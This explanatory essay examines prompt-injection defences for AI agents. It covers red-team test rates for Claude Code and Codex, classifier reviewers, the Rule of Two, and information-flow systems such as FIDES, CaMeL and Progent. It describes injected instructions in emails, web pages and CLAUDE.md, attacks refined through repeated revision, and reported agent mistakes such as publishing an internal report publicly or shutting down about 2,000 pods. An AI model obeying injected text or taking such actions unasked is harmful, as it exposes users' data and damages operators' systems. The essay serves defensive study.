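Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to attack Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with prompt injections in July. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each ten times, for 720 attempts per model and setting. An attack succeeded if it led to an action that would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. Both agents used the same browser connection, without the protections built into either company's own browser extension.

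| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | With the product's automatic reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude figures are weak evidence of how well the reviewer works, because almost no attacks would have succeeded without it. If the average covers 720 attempts on each of the three models, 0.09% is two successes in 2,160. The Codex figures are more informative. The Codex reviewer seems to have stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the comparison, so the rate may have changed.

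Even for attacks of the same kind, zero successes don't prove that the success rate is zero. After *n* independent attempts with no success, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*, or 0.4% for 720 attempts. But the 720 attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario aren't independent. If we count each scenario once, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could contain an attack that works.

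A larger limitation is that Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The attacks were therefore new to every model in the comparison, but the test measured only whether attacks designed for one model transfer to others. An attacker targeting Opus 5 could subscribe to Claude Code, practise on the model in auto mode and revise the text after every refusal. In experiments by Nasr and colleagues and by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, attacks that had almost never worked often succeeded after such revision.

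A small test suggests that auto mode isn't immune to such effort. In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley cites an outside researcher, Rehberger, who reported on 26 August 2026 that attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs. The main attack succeeded in three of five runs. That is enough to show that the attack can work, but five runs are far too few to estimate how often it would.

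### Do better models weaken the premise of the rule?

The low rates on 2026 models weaken one argument for the Rule of Two. When crude injections often worked, a developer had to expect that any agent reading strangers' mail would eventually obey one. An attacker who copies an old injection from the internet will usually fail against the newest Claude models, so the chance of a hijack *p* in the bound *p* × *L* has fallen for that kind of attacker.

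The rule sets a stricter condition for when it stops applying. At a success rate of 0.09%, an attacker who sent one message to each of 10,000 agents would still hijack nine on average. The success rate *p* also depends on the attacker's effort, whereas the greatest possible loss *L* depends on what the agent can reach. A developer might reasonably accept the measured risk for an agent that could lose an afternoon's work. The same test result is much weaker support for accepting the risk with an agent that can move a company's money, because attackers would have reason to spend months adapting their attacks.

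### Where a model reviewer does better

The main argument for model review is that human reviewers lose attention. In Anthropic's comparison with 1,053 testers, the classifier's performance stayed flat while people's declined. A model can also review background work when nobody is available to approve a call.

Many users switch off permission prompts. They may be more willing to leave a classifier on if it rarely blocks ordinary work. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a refusal.

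Anthropic describes internal incidents in which the classifier stopped an agent's mistake. In one, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended other training jobs. Neither case involved an attacker, and the Rule of Two wouldn't necessarily have required a checkpoint in either. Model review can therefore also catch mistakes by the [BC] agents that the rule leaves unsupervised.

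### What the reviewer has in common with the agent

Two checks give much more protection than one only if they tend to fail on different attacks. The chance that an attack succeeds is the chance that it hijacks the agent multiplied by the chance that the reviewer allows the resulting call, given that the agent was hijacked. An attack that deceives one model may also deceive another, so the reviewer's average error rate can be misleadingly low.

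Keeping tool results from the classifier removes one source of shared failure, because text in those results can't mislead both models. Other sources remain. The classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, so in a session that uses Sonnet 5, the same model proposes and reviews each call. If it misjudges a harmful command as harmless, it may do so in both roles.

Some outside text can also reach the classifier. It reads CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for the agent, which a stranger may have written if the project was downloaded. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, reports that auto mode allowed every call presented to it when the researchers put the instruction for that call in the user's message. Deferring to the user is usually right, but a user who pastes a stranger's email into a request may give the stranger's words the same authority. The researchers had to test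 auto mode from inside Claude Code because Anthropic hasn't released its source, which also makes such results harder for outsiders to explain.

Users have more control than Michael and Roesner found in many products. According to Anthropic's documentation, users can describe which services they trust, add rules that always deny a call, and require a human decision on chosen tools even in auto mode. But they can't change the limits of three and twenty refusals, and in most sessions the only reason the agent gets for a refusal is the fixed text "Blocked by classifier".

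### Whether this meets Meta's exception

For a coding agent whose work a programmer can undo, the evidence suggests that auto mode is at least as good as routine human approval. Much of that evidence comes from Anthropic, but the classifier did much better than the testers. If Meta uses "reliable" to mean only as good as routine human approval, a model can meet that standard.

An email assistant is a harder case. Suppose Email-Bot's owner writes "deal with this morning's mail", and the bot proposes to send a price list to an unfamiliar address. A reviewer that sees only the owner's request and the proposed call can't tell whether the bot is answering a new customer or following an injected instruction. If it blocks every such message, the bot can't answer new customers. If it reads the incoming email to find out, the attacker can give it injected instructions too. A plausible forged enquiry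 would still look genuine, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem implies.

Ordinary code could confirm that the address belongs to a known customer, and a person could phone to check. Both checks use information that the attacker doesn't control, which a second model doesn't bring in by itself. So for an agent with all three properties and serious powers, a model's approval alone doesn't meet the stricter standard of withstanding an attacker who adapts. A model can still screen tool calls before a person or a fixed rule decides on the most consequential ones.

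Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even as it makes auto mode the default. In March it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who already approves every action carefully. A company can follow the recommendation by adding a rule that requires a person's approval before every production deployment. This helps only if the person reads the request, which is more likely if the classifier handles the routine calls and such requests come up only a few times a week.

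## Do permissions that follow individual data flows do better?

The Rule of Two applies to a session as a whole. Once Email-Bot has read a stranger's message and opened a private file, the software holds every outgoing call, whatever the call contains and whoever would receive it. With information-flow control, the software labels each piece of data, carries the labels along as the agent works, and checks them before each action. This can allow some actions that the Rule of Two would interrupt and stop some that it would let through, but it depends on someone getting the labels right.

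### How labels spread

Each piece of data gets two labels. The trust label is T if only trusted people could have written the data, and U if an outsider could have. The secrecy label lists who may read the data. Software can build this list from an email's sender and recipients.

When a model combines several pieces of data, its output inherits the strictest label among them. One untrusted input makes the output untrusted, and only people who may read every input may read the output. If *z* comes from *x* and *y*, its label is

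ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*).

The symbol ⊔, the join, works on trust and secrecy separately. For example:

- T ⊔ U = U
- {Ann, Ben, Cleo} ⊔ {Ben, Cleo, Dev} = {Ben, Cleo}

This labeling is deliberately cautious. The software can't tell whether a stranger's email in the context window influenced a particular sentence in the model's answer, so it labels the sentence as untrusted even if the email had no effect. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) mentions a more lenient method, which finds the messages that influenced an answer, generates the answer again from those messages alone, and gives it only their labels.

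### What the software checks before a call

Kolluri and colleagues use two policies from Costa and colleagues' work:

- **Trusted action.** A consequential call, such as a payment or a deletion, may run only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context, meaning that no untrusted text was in the model's context window.
- **Permitted flow.** Data may go out only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

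Both fit one formula. Let ℓ be the label of the context in which the model chose the call, and ℓᵢ the label of the call's *i*-th argument. The policy sets a limit π for the decision and a limit πᵢ for each argument. The call complies if

ℓ ⊑ π and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every *i*,

where ⊑ means "no stricter than". For a trusted action, π requires the label T. For a permitted flow, if *S* is the set of people who may read the data and *R* is the set of recipients, the condition is *R* ⊆ *S*.

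In Kolluri and colleagues' version, a call that sends data needs to satisfy only one of the two policies. If nothing untrusted is in the context, the software allows the call, on the assumption that the user intended the disclosure. Otherwise, it allows the call only if the recipients are on the list of permitted readers. A developer who wants stricter control can require both policies.

Suppose Dana, the customer from the earlier example, emails a question about the price list, and the owner asks Email-Bot to answer her. The list is confidential, but Dana and a colleague named Luis may see it.

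| In the context window | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's request | T | Anyone |
| Price list | T | Owner, Dana, Luis |
| Dana's email | U | Owner, Dana |
| Everything together | U | Owner, Dana |

The bot's reply inherits the label in the last row. Sending it to Dana fails the trusted-action policy because her email is in the context, but it satisfies the permitted-flow policy because {Dana} ⊆ {Owner, Dana}, so the reply goes out without approval. If Dana's email had contained a hidden instruction to send the list to an outside address, that call would fail both policies and the software would hold it.

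The permitted-flow policy controls where private data goes but doesn't check whether a message is honest, so a hijacked bot could still send Dana a false price in the owner's name. Costa and colleagues point out that this policy alone doesn't prevent injection and only limits what an injection can achieve.

### The Rule of Two as a coarse flow policy

The Rule of Two can be derived from the policy for sending data by making the labels cruder. If the whole session has a single label, everything the agent has read counts as an input to every call. If the list of readers is also replaced with two values, public and sensitive, and all recipients are treated alike, then *R* ⊆ *S* is true exactly when the session contains nothing sensitive. Since a call needs to satisfy only one policy, the software holds it only if the session is both untrusted and sensitive, which is the two-flag check described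 earlier.

The Rule of Two allows a call that changes something if the session is either trusted or free of sensitive data and systems. Flow control requires a trusted context for such a call, even if no private data is involved.

| Call | Rule of Two | Flow control |
|---|---|---|
| Email-Bot sends Luis the price list before reading any outside text | Runs | Runs |
| Email-Bot answers Dana using prices she may see | Held | Runs |
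| Email-Bot sends the prices to an unknown address after reading Dana's email | Held | Held |
| An [AC] browser agent posts a review because a stranger's page told it to | Runs | Held |

The last row shows the gap that Willison noticed when he objected to calling the [AC] pair safe. The trusted-action policy closes this gap if the developer classifies posting a review as consequential. Developers therefore have to decide which calls are consequential instead of which systems are sensitive.

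Simple flow control also has a serious drawback, because with enough reading, every session would end up with the strictest possible label. The browser agent could not fill in any form after reading its first web page, which would make it nearly useless for research. If Email-Bot also read a message that only the owner and another customer, Omar, may see, only the owner would be permitted to read everything in the context, and the software would hold even the reply to Dana.

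### Planning without seeing the text

CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, avoid much of this by keeping untrusted text out of the planning model's context window. They build on Willison's 2023 Dual LLM pattern, in which one model plans and a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of his three latest emails and wants it sent to a colleague on Slack, a workplace messaging service. In FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, this works as follows:

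1. The planning model calls the tool that reads email. The software stores the messages in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarize the contents of that variable. The summary goes into a second variable.
3. The planner calls the Slack tool with the colleague's name and the name of the second variable. The software inserts the summary just before the call runs.

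A hostile email can affect the summary, but not the planner's choice of tool or recipient, because the planner never reads the email. The decision to send is therefore trusted, and a policy can require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message. The attacker can still spoil the result, for instance by making the quarantined model return an empty summary.

FIDES hides only data that would make the context's label stricter. For example, the planner may receive an email's date while the subject and body stay in variables. If the planner can't continue without the hidden text, it can open the variable, but the context then counts as untrusted and the software restricts later calls.

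Sometimes the planner needs only a yes or no, such as whether someone has requested a meeting that it should add to the calendar. FIDES can have the quarantined model answer only yes or no, then extract the details into another variable for the calendar tool. Costa and colleagues suggest a less restrictive policy that accepts this answer, since a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an injection, but their experiments didn't use such constrained answers.

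Google DeepMind's CaMeL is stricter. Its planning model writes a program in restricted Python, and, as Kolluri and colleagues explain, this plan can't depend on what the tools later return. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the system labels inputs by origin and checks policies when each tool call runs. These checks can stop leaks that a sandbox would miss. If a sandbox permits outgoing email, an injection can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message, but CaMeL can block the message based on where its contents came from.

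*Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticizes the use of Python. Features such as exceptions, which let a program jump elsewhere when something goes wrong, make it hard to determine in advance how information will flow. The paper recommends a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions.

### What FIDES proves, and what it leaves out

FIDES guarantees that a call satisfies the policy or doesn't run. For secrecy, Costa and colleagues prove a property known as explicit secrecy. Take two sets of stored data, *d*₁ and *d*₂, that are identical in everything public and differ only in secrets. If the agent performs the same sequence of steps *g* on both, the public data must still be identical afterwards:

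if *d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) =ₗ *g*(*d*₂),

where =ₗ means "equal in everything public". The agent therefore can't copy a secret into a public place.

An agent whose permissions follow data flows can still reveal a secret through its choice of steps. Suppose an agent reads a medical result and searches for a specialist only if the result is positive. Anyone who sees the search learns the result, even though the agent copied nothing from it. Preventing such leaks completely would mean forbidding almost every public action after the agent had read anything private. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive, so they accept some leaks of this kind and note that web browsers make the same compromise.

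The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. An ordinary agent without checks carried out 152 injected tasks. With policy checks, the researchers counted no successful injections against any of the designs, although AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three against FIDES. Across the tests, the cases they discounted included messages the policy allowed and attacks that changed only the wording of an answer. Their count of zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, although some still had an effect.

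Hiding the text let the agent complete more tasks under the same checks. Adding the checks to an ordinary agent cut the share of banking tasks it completed from 98.8% to 37.5%, and the share of Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20.0%. FIDES with the same checks completed 52.5% of banking tasks and 47.6% of Slack tasks, which is still far below the unprotected agent.

The security result depends heavily on the labels. AgentDojo doesn't supply any, so Costa and colleagues marked a type of field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. FIDES's labels therefore covered every place where an attack would appear, but a company labelling its own data doesn't know those places in advance.

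### Rules about tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) controls permissions without labelling data. It is a software layer between the agent and its tools, with rules that allow or forbid particular tools with particular arguments. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request, before any outside text arrives, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Since a hostile email could influence those proposals, ordinary code checks each one. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the current rules *P* allow, new rules *P*′ take effect automatically only if

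*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can be met, checks whether a proposed rule would allow anything new. If it would, the rule needs approval. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can shrink but not grow, a guarantee that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. For example, if instructions injected through an email lead the model to propose a rule for forwarding the inbox, the solver detects that the rule would permit a new action, and the approver can refuse it.

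On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On ASB, another prompt injection benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. All of these tests used GPT-4o, and the software automatically approved every proposed expansion to imitate a careless user. The low rates therefore show that the model wrote sensible rules, but they don't measure the benefit of requiring approval. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded.

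Only 6% of the proposed rule changes were expansions, which suggests few interruptions. The figure doesn't measure how often a user would have to answer a prompt, though, because it is a share of rule changes rather than of tool calls or tasks.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which are easy to get wrong when written by hand. It also warns that hostile tool results may cause the update mechanism to loosen the restrictions. The solver's check addresses the second problem if the approver refuses bad expansions, but it can't fix initial rules that were too permissive.

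Rules about single calls also can't track a secret from one step to another. In the earlier project update example, Email-Bot included a colleague's salary in a message to an approved recipient. A Progent rule that allows any text to that recipient would let the message through. Flow control would hold it because the recipient isn't allowed to see the salary.

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, make the same criticism of pattern-based permission rules and approval prompts. Their alternative, TACIT, checks data flows before anything runs. The agent writes its actions as a program in Scala, a language whose compiler can track which files, connections and other powers each piece of code can use. Secret data arrives in a wrapper that accepts only code without any such powers. An agent could compare confidential contracts inside the wrapper, but the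 compiler would reject a program that would write their text to an unprotected file. The approach relies on the compiler, the library of tools and the developer's decision about which files are secret, but not on the agent's model behaving well.

| System | Guarantee | What has to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Tool results can't change the plan, and each call passes a check on the origin of its data | Origin labels, policies and the program that runs the plan |
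| FIDES | No call runs unless its labels satisfy the policy | Trust labels, reader lists and policies |
| Progent | The set of allowed calls grows only with approval | The initial rules and each approval |

### Counting approvals as well as completed tasks

In earlier evaluations, agents with flow-control defences completed up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks than agents without them. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair because it ignores how many human approvals each agent needs.

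The defended agents had to finish without help because the software refused any call that broke the policy, while the undefended agents could make any call. To be comparably secure, an undefended agent would need a person to approve each consequential call, but the evaluations didn't account for the work of giving those approvals.

Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures that do count them. Let *v* be the number of calls in a run that need approval.

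- HITL load (for "human in the loop") is the sum of *v* over all the tasks that the agent completes.
- TCR@*k*, the task completion rate at *k*, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with *v* ≤ *k*.

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes three of them with zero, one and four approvals, and fails the fourth. Its HITL load is 5, its TCR@0 is 25%, its TCR@1 is 50%, and its completion rate with unlimited approvals is 75%.

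The comparison depends heavily on whether both agents are allowed the same number of approvals. With OpenAI's o3-mini and no approvals, an agent with simple flow checks completed 35.5% of AgentDojo tasks, while an ordinary agent completed 24.3%. With unlimited approvals, both completed 62.5%, and the checks reduced the HITL load from 48.2 to 32.4. Comparing the ordinary agent with unlimited approvals to the agent with flow checks and no approvals would make the checks appear to lower task completion by 27 percentage points.

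This argument assumes that the alternative to flow control is a person who answers every prompt. Many users have already switched their prompts off, including in a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions. They get the ordinary agent's full completion rate with no interruptions and no protection. For them, a defence that refuses calls would make the agent less useful, and the old comparison describes the loss correctly.

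### How Prudentia reduces the number of prompts

Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, gives the planning model the security policy. FIDES doesn't, so its planner may open a hidden email unnecessarily and then be blocked from sending anything. Prudentia includes each tool's policy in the tool's description and gives the planner the label of its own context. Before opening a variable, the planner is supposed to state the reason for reading the text and the calls that will follow. It can also request endorsement of the text, which would let it carry out the ten-item to-do list with one interruption.

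These changes affect only planning. The checks still run in ordinary code, so a bad plan may lead to extra prompts or an unfinished task, but it won't allow a forbidden call to run without approval.

Kolluri and colleagues compared four agents on AgentDojo, running each experiment five times. The basic agent asked for approval of every consequential call, and the others asked only when a call failed the policy checks. Each cell gives the TCR@0 followed by the HITL load.

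| Model | Basic | Basic with flow checks | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0%, 59.4 | 38.4%, 39.4 | 50.3%, 7.8 | 42.5%, 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 24.3%, 48.2 | 35.5%, 32.4 | 50.1%, 18.8 | 59.1%, 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 32.8%, 48.6 | 42.5%, 34.6 | 53.2%, 36.8 | 59.4%, 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.1%, 52.0 | 43.4%, 40.4 | 57.1%, 41.3 | 72.7%, 7.3 |

Simple flow checks helped with every model, but Prudentia's advantage over FIDES depended on the model. With GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, Prudentia completed fewer tasks without approval than FIDES and needed more approvals. With GPT-5 set to high reasoning effort, Prudentia completed 72.7% of tasks without human approval, compared with 72.3% for the basic agent with unlimited approvals. On this benchmark, a capable planner recovered essentially all the usefulness that earlier systems had lost.

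HITL load can be misleading by itself because it leaves out failed tasks. FIDES had a load of only 7.8 with GPT-4o, partly because it completed 56.3% of tasks even with unlimited approvals. The basic agent completed 72.2%. The measure also counts every decision equally, although endorsing a long email is harder than approving one call.

The AgentDojo runs contained no attacks. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve the calls in successful runs and stop any call that came from an injection. Real people are much less reliable, judging by the experiments of Anthropic and Yan. When a hijacked agent proposes a forbidden call, Prudentia doesn't let it run automatically, but it may ask the user, who may approve it. The firm guarantee therefore covers only calls that run without approval. A company that wants it for every call would have to refuse forbidden calls outright, and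 TCR@0 measures the share of tasks the agent could still complete.

Kolluri and colleagues ran attacks on WASP, a benchmark for agents that operate a browser. It has 48 test cases on a simulated version of GitLab, a code-sharing site, and 36 on a simulated version of Reddit, a discussion site. In each case, the user asks the agent to comment on a post or upvote it, and the page contains text meant to divert the agent. They used GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini.

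Attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 29.2% of GitLab cases and 36.1% to 61.1% of Reddit cases, depending on the model, but never diverted Prudentia. The basic agent needed an average of 1.0 to 3.65 approvals per task, while Prudentia needed none. Prudentia completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent with every model on both sites. On Reddit with o3-mini, Prudentia completed 58.3% of tasks and the basic agent completed 25.0%, because injected instructions often confused the basic agent.

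WASP is an easy case for this kind of defence. An agent can upvote a post without reading it, so Prudentia never had to open the hidden text. Kolluri and colleagues report that FIDES does about as well. The result supports using flow control for tasks that don't require reading untrusted text, but an agent that has to decide which post deserves an upvote would face a harder problem.

Prudentia also costs more to run. With GPT-4o, the average AgentDojo task cost 0.4 to 1.1 US cents for the basic agent with flow checks and 3.9 to 6.3 cents for Prudentia, depending on the type of task. With o4-mini, the average number of turns on banking tasks rose from 2.6 to 7.9, which would make the agent noticeably slower. The researchers hadn't yet tried to reduce the cost or the number of turns.

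### Who supplies the labels?

Software can generate some labels automatically. It can take an email's readers from its sender and recipients, and it can check the sender's address with DMARC, a standard that mail servers use to detect forged senders. But a document may have reached people who aren't recorded as its readers, and a new file may have no useful history. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could relabel an untrusted document as trusted after an injection detector has passed it, but they warn that relying on detectors can weaken the guarantee. The attacks by Nasr and colleagues show how easily detectors can fail.

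Labels that are too coarse also block legitimate tasks. In one AgentDojo task, a user asks for a password-reset link that has arrived by email. FIDES couldn't return the right link because its labels didn't distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones. On WASP, Kolluri and colleagues marked posts and issue descriptions as untrusted, and the buttons and other elements the site supplied as trusted. This makes sense for GitLab but would be dangerous on an attacker's own website, where the attacker writes the buttons too.

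Flow control best suits a company that runs its own tools and knows where its records come from. For an assistant that connects to dozens of outside services, each with missing or unreliable labels, the Rule of Two may be more dependable because it needs only three judgements about each tool. If the developer marks everything uncertain as untrusted and private, flow control loses much of its advantage.

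It is also hard to give users control over policies. Michael and Roesner found that systems based on security labels usually give users little control. Users can often label their own request but not outside data or tools. CaMeL and FIDES build their policies into the system's design, so different users can't easily choose different policies. Asking users to write all the rules may not solve this, since Yan's participants mostly chose "ask", which postpones the decision. Michael and Roesner also note that none of the 21 proposals they reviewed includes a proof that its enforcement code is correct. The mathematical guarantees cover the designs, so a programming mistake could still break them.

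### When the plan depends on a stranger's text

Some tasks can't be planned without reading untrusted text. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's 97 user tasks by hand and found that the planner had to see such text in about 43% of Slack tasks and 44% of banking tasks, but only 10% of travel tasks and 5% of office tasks.

In the banking tasks, the user often asks the agent to read a file and do what it says. The text determines which payment the agent makes, so any trustworthy way of handling the task requires someone to judge the text or the payment. Flow control can identify where that judgement is needed, but it can't make it. Prudentia reduced the HITL load on tasks of this kind by up to 2.5 times, mainly by choosing between early endorsement and later approval.

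Hiding text can also lead to poor decisions. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the description of the relevant transaction, so the planner judged by the amount alone and changed the password. This broke no policy, and the benchmark counted the task as completed, but the same guess could be wrong for a user who had just paid for a holiday.

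### Predicting what a user would allow

Software could reduce the work of setting permissions by learning from a user's past decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants read short scenarios about subjects such as health, finance and entertainment, and decided which data the assistant could share. For instance, someone booking a domestic flight might let the assistant give a travel tool their date of birth but not their passport number.

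People tended to decide consistently within one kind of situation, and their choices often resembled other participants' choices. Wu and colleagues used both patterns by combining a language model, which predicted a user's next decision from a few earlier ones, with a method that drew on people with similar preferences. The combined system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Accuracy was 66.9% without any history from the user, and history from one to four requests improved it by 10.8%. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the system predicted only where it was confident, but it then made no prediction for the other decisions.

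Those results are good enough to suggest a default, but not to replace a security check. The system's precision was 92.8%. If that is the fraction of "share" predictions that were correct, users would have wanted to keep about 7% of the data it released private. The scenarios were also imaginary, so participants risked nothing by sharing too much.

Predictions may also reproduce bad habits, because a system trained on careless approvals will learn to approve similar requests. It would be safer for the system to predict who may read a new document and have the user confirm the list once. Ordinary code could then enforce that list on every later call.
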